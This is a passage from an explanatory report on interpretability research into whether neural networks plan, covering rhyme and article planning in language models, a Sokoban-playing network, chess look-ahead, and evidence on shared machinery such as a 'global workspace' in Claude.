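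As the model processes the sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word-piece. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every input. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from the activations. For example, a probe might use the activations at the word "is" to predict whether the next noun will be "accountant" or "biologist".

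A single activation rarely has a clear meaning because it may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another network to translate the activations into a much longer list, in which most entries are zero and each entry ideally responds to one concept. These entries are called *features*. For example, one feature might be active whenever a text concerns accountants. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. In one circuit, the words "financial records" might activate the "accountant" feature, which then activates a feature for saying "an" and makes the model more likely to write "an".

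To find out whether the network works this way, researchers have to interfere with it. In *ablation*, they switch off or replace a part of the network. If they switch off the "accountant" feature, "an" should become less likely. In *steering*, they strengthen a feature or add a different one. If they replace "accountant" with "biologist", the model should switch to "a". In *activation patching*, they copy activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another.

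### Why a predictable future is not a plan

A probe can predict what a model will write later even when the model has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the activations at 6 that the model will later write 14. But the model only has to add two each time, and 14 has no influence on its choice of 8.

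Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, in which models continued a story with one sentence introducing a new animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the model's activations before the sentence began. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that position with activations from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The sentences also did little to prepare for the animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same description would fit many other animals.

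Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next word-piece.
- *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit.

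In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form as soon as the model reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

The two conditions rule out mere prediction, but they are weaker than this report's definition of a planner. A model could meet both through a learned link between "accountant" and "an", without comparing courses of action.

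### Writing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest models never chose "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

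A related task shows that the smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to choose "is" or "are" before it states the number. Smaller models could write "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

The researchers then looked for features at the end of the prompt that represented the upcoming noun. When they switched these off in sentences a model had completed correctly, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

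The "accountant" feature might have favoured "an" directly, because the network represents the two words in similar ways. To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all others fixed. The boost then had a much weaker effect and hurt as often as it helped. So the feature seems to work largely by activating other features, including those for saying "a" or "an".

The model might also have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase. The same mechanism appears for "there is 1 dog", where Hanna and Ameisen consider a stored phrase much less plausible. But "there is 1" is also a common phrase, so the example doesn't rule out stored phrases altogether.

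The mechanism didn't work equally well in other languages. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", even the largest model chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time, and changing its few planning features had little effect. Chinese uses counting words that depend on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, swapping the planning features switched the counting word in about 20% to 52% of cases, and generally worked better in larger models.

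### Planning a rhyme

To make an article agree with its noun, a model has to look only a word or so ahead. A rhyming couplet gives it more room to plan, because the end of the second line has to match the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The result met both conditions, because a "rabbit" feature influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, and changing the planned word also changed the rest of the line.

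Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models, using 985 opening lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it mostly seemed to improvise, starting the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the end of a line of verse directed the model's attention (the mechanism that brings in information from earlier words) to the last word of the first line, where it picked up the rhyming sound.

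The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then compared how often the model completed each with the new rhyme. The rates were about equal, so steering had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that prepared for the rhyme.

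The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. Occasionally a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this while a model continued a children's story, it sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in to the feature's word, such as "a recurring" before "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and adapted the preceding words to it.

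The difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku may reflect the models' abilities, but it could also come from the methods. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. They also injected a rhyming sound, which dozens of words might match, whereas the "rabbit" feature represented a particular word. A line can lead up to the word "rabbit" more easily than to an unspecified word ending in "-ayed".

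*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) looked for where larger models keep the rhyme. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe predicted the rhyming word better from the line break than from the words after it. If probes were enough to show planning, all three models would seem to plan the rhyme at the line break.

Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with activations from a couplet with another rhyme, and counted how often the model's new line used that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the first line's last word worked in the early layers, but from around layer 30 patching the line break worked instead, switching the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme continued to depend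 on the last word. The estimate for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%, but the contrast between the models is clear.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Changing only the rhyme information these heads carried to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect. Model size alone can't explain why Gemma has this mechanism, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

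*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between smaller models. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A Gemma2 feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active at the end of the first line and at the line break after it. It isn't active at the break after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to complete.

Storing the rhyme at the line break is not necessarily a more advanced form of planning than looking it up later. A poet could copy the rhyming word onto a new page before starting the second line, or turn back to it just before finishing. The more important question is whether the rhyme shapes the words in between, which would be backward planning. Ma and Rui's patching experiment measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so it provides evidence only of forward planning.

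### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most complete account of learned planning is of a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the largest Qwen-3 model discussed above. It is recurrent, meaning it reuses the same layers and carries its activations from one step to the next. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels, and nobody gave it a program for looking ahead.

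In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that could predict which way boxes would move up to 50 steps in advance, with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to change the probe's prediction also changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. A similar probe predicted the agent's own path fairly well, but the same kind of edit worked only 7% of the time. This is another example of how a probe can predict behavior well without reliably identifying what the network uses.

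The network also sometimes walks in circles before it starts pushing boxes. Its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so they seem to give it time to plan. Six extra rounds of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each with one number for every square on the board. They identified 59 of the channels as *path channels*, which store future moves. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

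Suppose a box is on the first square of a straight corridor and its target is on the fifth. In simplified form, the network makes its plan as follows:

1. It marks a push to the right on square 1, where the box is, and another on square 4, next to the target.
2. It extends the plan forwards from the box to square 2 and backwards from the target to square 3. The two halves now meet.
3. It uses negative numbers to stop the path at the target and at any walls. If there is a wall in the corridor, the negative numbers spread back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
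4. If two routes lead from the box in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.
5. Other channels read the next move from the plan, and the agent makes it.

The researchers tested this account by changing the network. When they stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random. When they removed the connections that let competing routes weaken each other, both routes stayed active. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also show in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that the agent ignores a wall if they remove the negative numbers the wall produces.

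Knowing the algorithm let the researchers extend it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they made its path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, it could solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained separately, had learned the same main mechanisms.

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the narrow sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. The later study found that competing routes can be active together, but found no score for their length. The network generally takes short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this dependence on timing to make it take the longer of two paths.

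The network is a planner by the definition used here, because it chooses pushes based on where they lead. It can also handle one kind of new goal, since moving a target makes it produce a new plan. But its method depends on how boxes move between neighbouring squares, so it would not work for drawing up a timetable.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers had already found a less complete example in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network can also play well alone, choosing each move in a single pass. In certain positions, the network represented the move it would make after the opponent's reply and used that representation to choose its current move.

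Changing the activations for the square where that later move would land had a large effect. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner, one of the researchers, told Filan that interventions like this could cut the probability of the best move from 50 or 60% to around 10%, though in some puzzles they had no effect. Jenner also said the team didn't know the underlying algorithm. The network might search backward from a checkmate for ways to prepare for it, or forward from possible moves to what could follow each one.

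An informal test came closer to showing that the network weighs alternatives. In a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmate, blocking either one left the network's estimate of its chances of winning high, but blocking both lowered it. The team never ran this test on a large set of puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

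Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network doesn't always follow its look-ahead. They worked out which move it would choose after each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it found the solution partway through but finally chose another move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates the chances of winning gave the correct move a higher chance than the move the network chose.

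The correct move in these puzzles usually involved a sacrifice, and the network's later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Finding a planner inside a network therefore doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour the planner controls. Habitual behaviour doesn't rule out a planner either, because the network may have computed a better plan and overridden it.

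### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

Researchers understand these games well enough to know what a plan should look like. A plan is harder to recognise in a general-purpose language model, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to do so with GPT-OSS-20B. The model receives a written map of a grid and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. Besides the tests with useless keys, the study compares the model's moves with a map decoded from its activations.

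A probe identified the contents of about 70 to 75% of the grid squares from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was less reliable about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The researchers conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

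That is possible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, a higher share than on the decoded one, so the decoded map is an imperfect guide to what the model uses. An inaccurate map can also make mistakes look reasonable by chance. If the goal is above and to the right of the agent on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a map with the goal in the wrong place could do this for many bad moves.

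A second probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards. It got the first five moves all correct at most 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before reasoning. Guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves. Reasoning seemed to make the next move easier to predict from the activations, but the longer route harder.

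The study didn't establish that the model uses this information. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid, so this test doesn't identify a plan. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, the evidence suggests latent planning but doesn't establish it.

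### From planning in one domain to a general planner

The table applies the two conditions to each case, treating moves in a game like words in a sentence. It also lists what the system could plan for in the experiments.

| System | Does the represented future cause later behaviour? | Does it shape earlier steps to fit? | What it plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, articles and verbs | Yes, in the larger models | Yes, usually by one word | An upcoming noun or number |
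| Qwen-3, couplets | Often, in the larger models | Little evidence | A rhyming sound |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes | Yes | A particular rhyming word |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes | Not tested | A rhyming sound |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, over many moves | Boxes on targets |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes, in some positions | Yes, though later layers may override it | A winning line of play |
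| GPT-OSS-20B, grid world | Not established | Not established | A goal square |

Several of these systems plan, at least in a limited sense. But each result concerns one kind of goal, and the Sokoban and chess networks have learned only one game each. Language models could in principle use the same planner for rhymes, routes and timetables, but the Qwen-3 results suggest otherwise. The larger models planned for "an" but hardly at all for a rhyme, and the two tasks used different circuits.

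Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models acquire such abilities piecemeal, learning to plan first where planning is simple and often improves their predictions. Elsewhere, a model may rely on easier methods. That is an accumulation of separate skills, even though some of them involve planning. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output. When a model learns to predict existing text, by contrast, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a".

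This is not strong evidence about the most capable models of 2026. The Qwen-3 models are small by comparison, and the couplet experiments turned off their written reasoning, where a newer model might do most of its planning. Outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of commercial models, and feature-finding methods can miss a plan that the network represents in an unexpected way.

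A stronger test would change the goal inside the network. In a network that plays Sokoban, researchers could find an empty square, activate the channels that mark targets there, and see whether the agent pushes a box onto it. If it did, that would show that the goal is a separate input to the planning process, as in Wentworth's route-finding program. In a language model, researchers would need to change goals as different as a rhyme and a delivery route, then check whether the same part of the network produced both plans.

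## Do different kinds of planning share the same machinery?

A network that plans both rhymes and routes may have one planner or two unrelated ones. To tell which, researchers have to compare what the network does in both tasks, because finding each plan separately doesn't show whether the same machinery produced them. The result also depends on what researchers count as shared machinery.

Suppose a language model plans delivery rounds and building timetables. The two skills could have any of these in common:

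- *Components.* The same neurons or attention heads work on both plans. (A neuron is one of the network's smallest working parts, which combines many numbers into a single activation.)
- *Representations.* The network records the same fact in the same form for both. "The bridge closes at two" produces one pattern of activations, whether the model is routing vans or booking cranes.
- *Procedure.* The network works out both plans by the same steps, such as working backwards from a deadline, but has a separate set of components for each.

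Tasks can share components without sharing representations. Suppose routing raises two neurons by 1 each, while scheduling raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If a later part of the network adds the two changes, it gets 2 from routing and 0 from scheduling. If it subtracts the second from the first, it gets 0 from routing and 2 from scheduling. Both tasks use both neurons, but their signals don't interfere. Researchers call a pattern such as "both up" or "one up, one down" a *direction*.

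Different neurons can also produce the same representation, because each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. For example, routing neurons and scheduling neurons could both add the direction that represents "two o'clock". The same procedure can also arise in places that have no connection to each other, as it did in the separately trained Sokoban networks.

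A general planner needs shared components, because one process has to choose the actions in every domain. It also needs shared representations wherever goals and facts enter it, or it couldn't accept a goal from a new domain. A separate copy of the same procedure for each domain is not enough, because a network with one look-ahead routine for routes and another for timetables would have none for planning an evacuation. A transformer may need several copies of a step in successive layers, but it would still have a single planner if every copy served every domain.

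The sharing also has to include the part that chooses actions for their expected results. Shared language or a shared town map isn't enough.

### Counting shared neurons

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits a small language model uses for two simple tasks: working out which of two people received something, and naming the colour of an object in a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. But both tasks amount to finding the right word earlier in the text and copying it, so the result is weak evidence about whether tasks that differ more also share attention heads.

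*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, using 46 tasks and six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested everyday physics and nine tested understanding of people. The researchers chose these four domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain.

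Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every neuron a score for each pair:

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × effect of the neuron on the answer

If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the right answer's lead, its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if it responds identically to both problems or has no effect on the answer.

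For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

This measure, called the Jaccard index, understates the share of each set that is common to both. Two sets of 2,000 neurons with an overlap of 12.9% have about 457 neurons in common, or 23% of each set. With an overlap of 3.0%, they have about 117 in common, or 6% of each. Two random sets of 2,000 from a network of 2 million neurons would have only about two in common, an overlap of 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap between tasks from different domains is about 60 times that.

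Random sets drawn from the whole network understate the overlap expected by chance, because the important neurons for all three kinds of reasoning lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. If every set came from the same tenth of the network, the chance overlap would rise to 0.5%, a sixth of the observed 3.0%. The three kinds of reasoning therefore rely on largely different neurons, but they share more than chance would explain.

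The choice of 0.1% also affects the overlap. The table shows the average overlap when the researchers kept fewer or more neurons, alongside the overlap expected from random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept for each task | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

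With the smallest sets of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap more than five times as much as other tasks, but with the largest sets they overlap only 1.4 times as much. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but that doesn't account for all of the 10.2% overlap. The separation is clearest among the most important neurons, and a planner that contributed a little to many tasks might be among the less important ones.

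Overlap alone doesn't show that a model needs the shared neurons, so Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for every pair of tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. Ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by less than half a point, so the ablations didn't harm every task equally. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that could be due to chance.

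These figures depend on the kind of ablation. The researchers replaced each activation with its value on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, they also tested replacing activations with their average. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons this way lowered scores by 8.0 points on other formal tasks and 0.6 elsewhere, so the losses were smaller but still greater on formal tasks. Ablating 5% of the same model's neurons by the original method lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 outside it. With that many neurons ablated, the loss outside the domain could come from removing shared machinery or from damaging the model more generally.

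### Words, formats and what the method misses

Tasks from the same domain tend to use similar words, which could produce neuron overlap even if the model reasoned about them separately. To check, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups, first by neuron overlap and then by similarity of wording. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the four domains, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of wording scored 0.39. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that fails most of the reasoning tasks. Its neuron overlap separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

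These checks control for the wording of the questions better than for the form of the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks and some of the coding tasks have numerical answers, so neurons for producing numbers might account for part of their overlap. The GPT-2 results can't rule this out, because GPT-2 usually favoured the same answer to both problems in a pair and so had little activity that distinguished one answer from the other.

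Format could also create overlap between domains. The seven physics tasks that the researchers built show the model two solved examples before the question, and so do three of the social tasks. Physics has the highest overlap with other domains (4.7%), and language has the lowest (1.0%). The remaining overlap is more likely to come mainly from neurons for following instructions or reading examples than from neurons that are important for everything, because the language tasks would use those general neurons too and so should overlap more than they do.

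None of the 46 tasks requires the model to choose a series of actions. Some take several steps, such as adding three numbers or following a chain of if–then statements, and one is to infer what a person who goes to the gym every day wants. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Routing and timetabling might both count as formal reasoning, and if so, the study suggests they would share neurons. A network could use different neurons for arithmetic and for people's feelings and still have a single planner for every practical task.

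The method could also miss a planner, because it scores neurons by how much their activity changes between two versions of the same problem. Suppose a model compares two routes, and the second version changes the length of one road. Neurons that represent the length would score highly, but those that carry out the comparison might be equally active in both versions and score close to zero. The study also leaves out attention heads, which carried the planned rhyme in Gemma-3-27B.

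Han and colleagues suggest that training separates skills because this reduces interference. If arithmetic and social reasoning used the same neurons, an update that improved one could damage the other. This is a reason to doubt that training favours one compact planner, but only where the domains need different computations. An update that improves route planning would also help timetable planning if both need the same computation.

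### Isolating logic

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for directions instead of neurons. They gave two models short arguments, such as "If the lamp is on, the room is warm. The room is warm. Therefore, the lamp is on." The model had to answer 1 if the argument was valid or 2 if it was invalid. This example is invalid because something else may have warmed the room. They then searched each layer for the smallest set of directions that would preserve the model's answers when everything else was replaced with average activations.

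In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, two directions were enough for the model to judge arguments. In Gemma-4-12B, one was enough. With only these directions left, the models still judged 96% to 99% of arguments correctly, including arguments with made-up words, but they failed at factual questions, memory tests and arithmetic. When the researchers removed only these directions, accuracy on the arguments fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the other tasks were almost unaffected.

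This could be evidence that logic has its own machinery, but the directions might only carry the verdict on whether an argument is valid. A single number is enough to record that verdict, and the directions appeared at about the depth where probes could first read it reliably. Earlier layers might do the reasoning, perhaps with machinery that other tasks also use, and pass on only the result. Removing the directions would then hurt performance on logic even though the reasoning happens elsewhere.

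The result was less clear-cut on a longer task, in which the models had to follow a chain of statements about invented categories. This task is closer to planning because each step depends on the one before. Removing the logic directions hurt performance, and so did keeping only those directions. Multi-step reasoning therefore seems to require both the logic directions and something outside them.

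Kean and Boix-Adsera also found that the answer format can make two skills look as if they share machinery. In the last layer they studied in Qwen3-8B, removing the logic directions reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0% when the answers were 1 or 2, but did no harm when the same questions had A and B as answers. In that layer, the directions controlled the choice between the digits 1 and 2. A researcher who had used only the digits might have concluded that logic and factual knowledge share a mechanism. In the middle layers, removing the directions had little effect on factual questions even when the answers were digits, so the answer format can't explain the separation between logic and factual knowledge there.

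### A workspace for many tasks

The best evidence for shared machinery concerns representations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrowed the idea of a *global workspace* from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many otherwise separate processes can use.

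To find such a store, the researchers looked for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a small change in the activations at one layer and measures how it affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer / small change in the chosen layer)

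The result is a table of numbers that translates the activations of the chosen layer into those of the final layer. The model's own output step then converts the translated activations into a score for every word-piece. In any one text, an activation may lead to a certain word for incidental reasons, but after averaging, only links that hold across many texts remain strong.

For example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 such questions.

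These directions form a space that the researchers call the J-space. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether different processes use the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap to several kinds of question. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. They tried four kinds of question for each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), making 192 attempts in all. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 attempts (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The swap failed more often when the original concept was only faintly visible in the lens, so either the model was using another representation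 or the lens had captured the right one badly.

The workspace can hold plans as well as facts. In one couplet, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it. In another example, the model had to repeat an earlier choice or switch, depending on how that choice had turned out. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed its decision. Rhymes and strategies can therefore take the same form inside the network, but these are individual examples, each with a different swap.

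The network's structure is also consistent with a workspace. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but amplifies a single neuron's typical output hardly more than a random direction. Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-space directions to later positions in the text. To test these heads, the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. Ablating 1% of the heads in the workspace layers reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. These connections show that many parts of the network can use the workspace, but not which parts choose actions.

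### What fails without the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a band of layers. They spared words the model was about to output, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop it from answering. Even the strongest version barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. But the model did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and questions with a hidden intermediate step. It fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on these tasks.

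The contrast rules out damage that harms everything equally, but it could still partly reflect the form of the answers. The tasks that survived require the model to pick an option, give a verdict or copy words from the text, while most of those that suffered require it to produce something new. In a separate experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage required new text but didn't depend on the swapped representation, which suggests that the form of the answers isn't the whole explanation.

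The researchers conclude that the model uses the workspace when it has to apply information flexibly, and that routine processing can bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it. None of the fourteen tasks in the ablation experiment required a series of actions, though the sonnet task probably comes closest to planning. Ablation reduced performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. A model that writes down its plan may therefore need the workspace less.

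### Can specialised modules share a workspace?

Global workspace theory includes both specialised modules and a workspace that connects them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, explain that the brain has specialised processors for tasks such as vision and language. The workspace lets these processors exchange information and combine to perform new tasks.

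The two findings about language models are also compatible. Han and colleagues compared neurons, while the workspace consists of directions in the residual stream. Neurons for physics and neurons for arithmetic can be mostly different and still add their results to the stream in a common form. But neither study shows both that the neurons are mostly separate and that their results share a form. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of distinct modules, and the neuron study used other models and didn't look for shared directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose comparing their logic directions with the J-space, which would help connect the two lines of work.

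Dehaene and Naccache go further and say the workspace emerges in training because it is useful for flexible planning. That is plausible, but the experiments examined finished models and didn't test why training produced the workspace. They also didn't show that the workspace does any planning.

In the evacuation example, a workspace could be the shared memory that keeps the routes and the timetable consistent, but it couldn't make trade-offs between them. Finding a workspace is therefore compatible with separate skills that share parts, a router that picks specialists, or a single planner. It is evidence only against the design in which nothing connects the skills.

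The workspace may also be too small to hold a long plan at once. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The lens also doesn't show how words relate, so "ambulance", "bus" and "bridge" might all appear without any indication of which vehicle crosses first. The model could store the order in a form that the lens can't read, or outside the workspace.

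Some of the experiments that Dehaene and Naccache inspired come closer to the control that planning requires. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but when it had to name a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need the representation to hold back an obvious response. In another experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurts the model's predictions when many irrelevant words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. A planner would need to hold back responses and retain information, but so would a system that only follows instructions and remembers them.

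### A test that crosses domains

A better test would begin with a component that plans in one domain and predict what it does in another. Suppose researchers start with routes and then move on to building timetables:

1. *Find a component that chooses routes.* The best first road should depend on what comes later, so that the model has to look ahead. Disabling the component should make it choose slower routes, although it can still state the length of each road and follow a route that someone else has planned.
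2. *Predict its effect on timetables before testing it.* If the component is part of a general planner, disabling it should lead to slower timetables. The model should still know how long each job takes and which jobs have to come first.
3. *Change only the goal.* The researchers would find the direction that distinguishes "fastest" from "cheapest" in route problems, then swap it in both kinds of problem without changing the written request.

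Disabling the component could make timetables worse just by damaging the model's ability to read or add. As in the training experiments, the researchers would therefore need matched tasks without planning, such as adding up the cost of a finished timetable. They would also need a control ablation of other components that matter equally for ordinary text. The loss specific to planning would be:

specific loss = (P₁ − P₂) − (N₁ − N₂)

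P₁ is the score on timetable planning after the control ablation, and P₂ is the score after disabling the route component. N₁ and N₂ are the corresponding scores on the matched tasks. If the planning score falls from 80% to 50% while the matched-task score falls from 90% to 85%, the specific loss is 30 − 5, or 25 percentage points. If the matched-task score falls from 90% to 60% instead, the specific loss is zero, and the component probably does something that both kinds of task need.

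For the change of goal, suppose a motorway route takes two hours and costs $30, while a back road takes three hours and costs $5. On the building site, overtime would finish the job in four days for $9,000, while normal shifts would take six days and cost $6,000. A model looking for the fastest plan should choose the motorway and overtime. After the goal is swapped to the cheapest plan, it should choose the back road and normal shifts. The motorway should be the cheaper route in half of the problems, so that the model can't succeed by associating "cheap" with "back road". Each total should also require adding up the times or costs of several steps.

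The goal swap isn't sufficient without the ablation, as the table shows.

| Arrangement in the network | After disabling the route component | After swapping the goal found in routes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planners, each with its own representation of the goal | Only routes get worse | Only routes change |
| Separate planners that use the same representation of the goal | Only routes get worse | Both plans change |
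| Separate planners that depend on a shared part for reading or adding | Routes, timetables and matched tasks all get worse if the disabled component is that part | Depends on whether they share the goal |
| One planner | Both plans get worse, but matched tasks hardly do | Both plans change |

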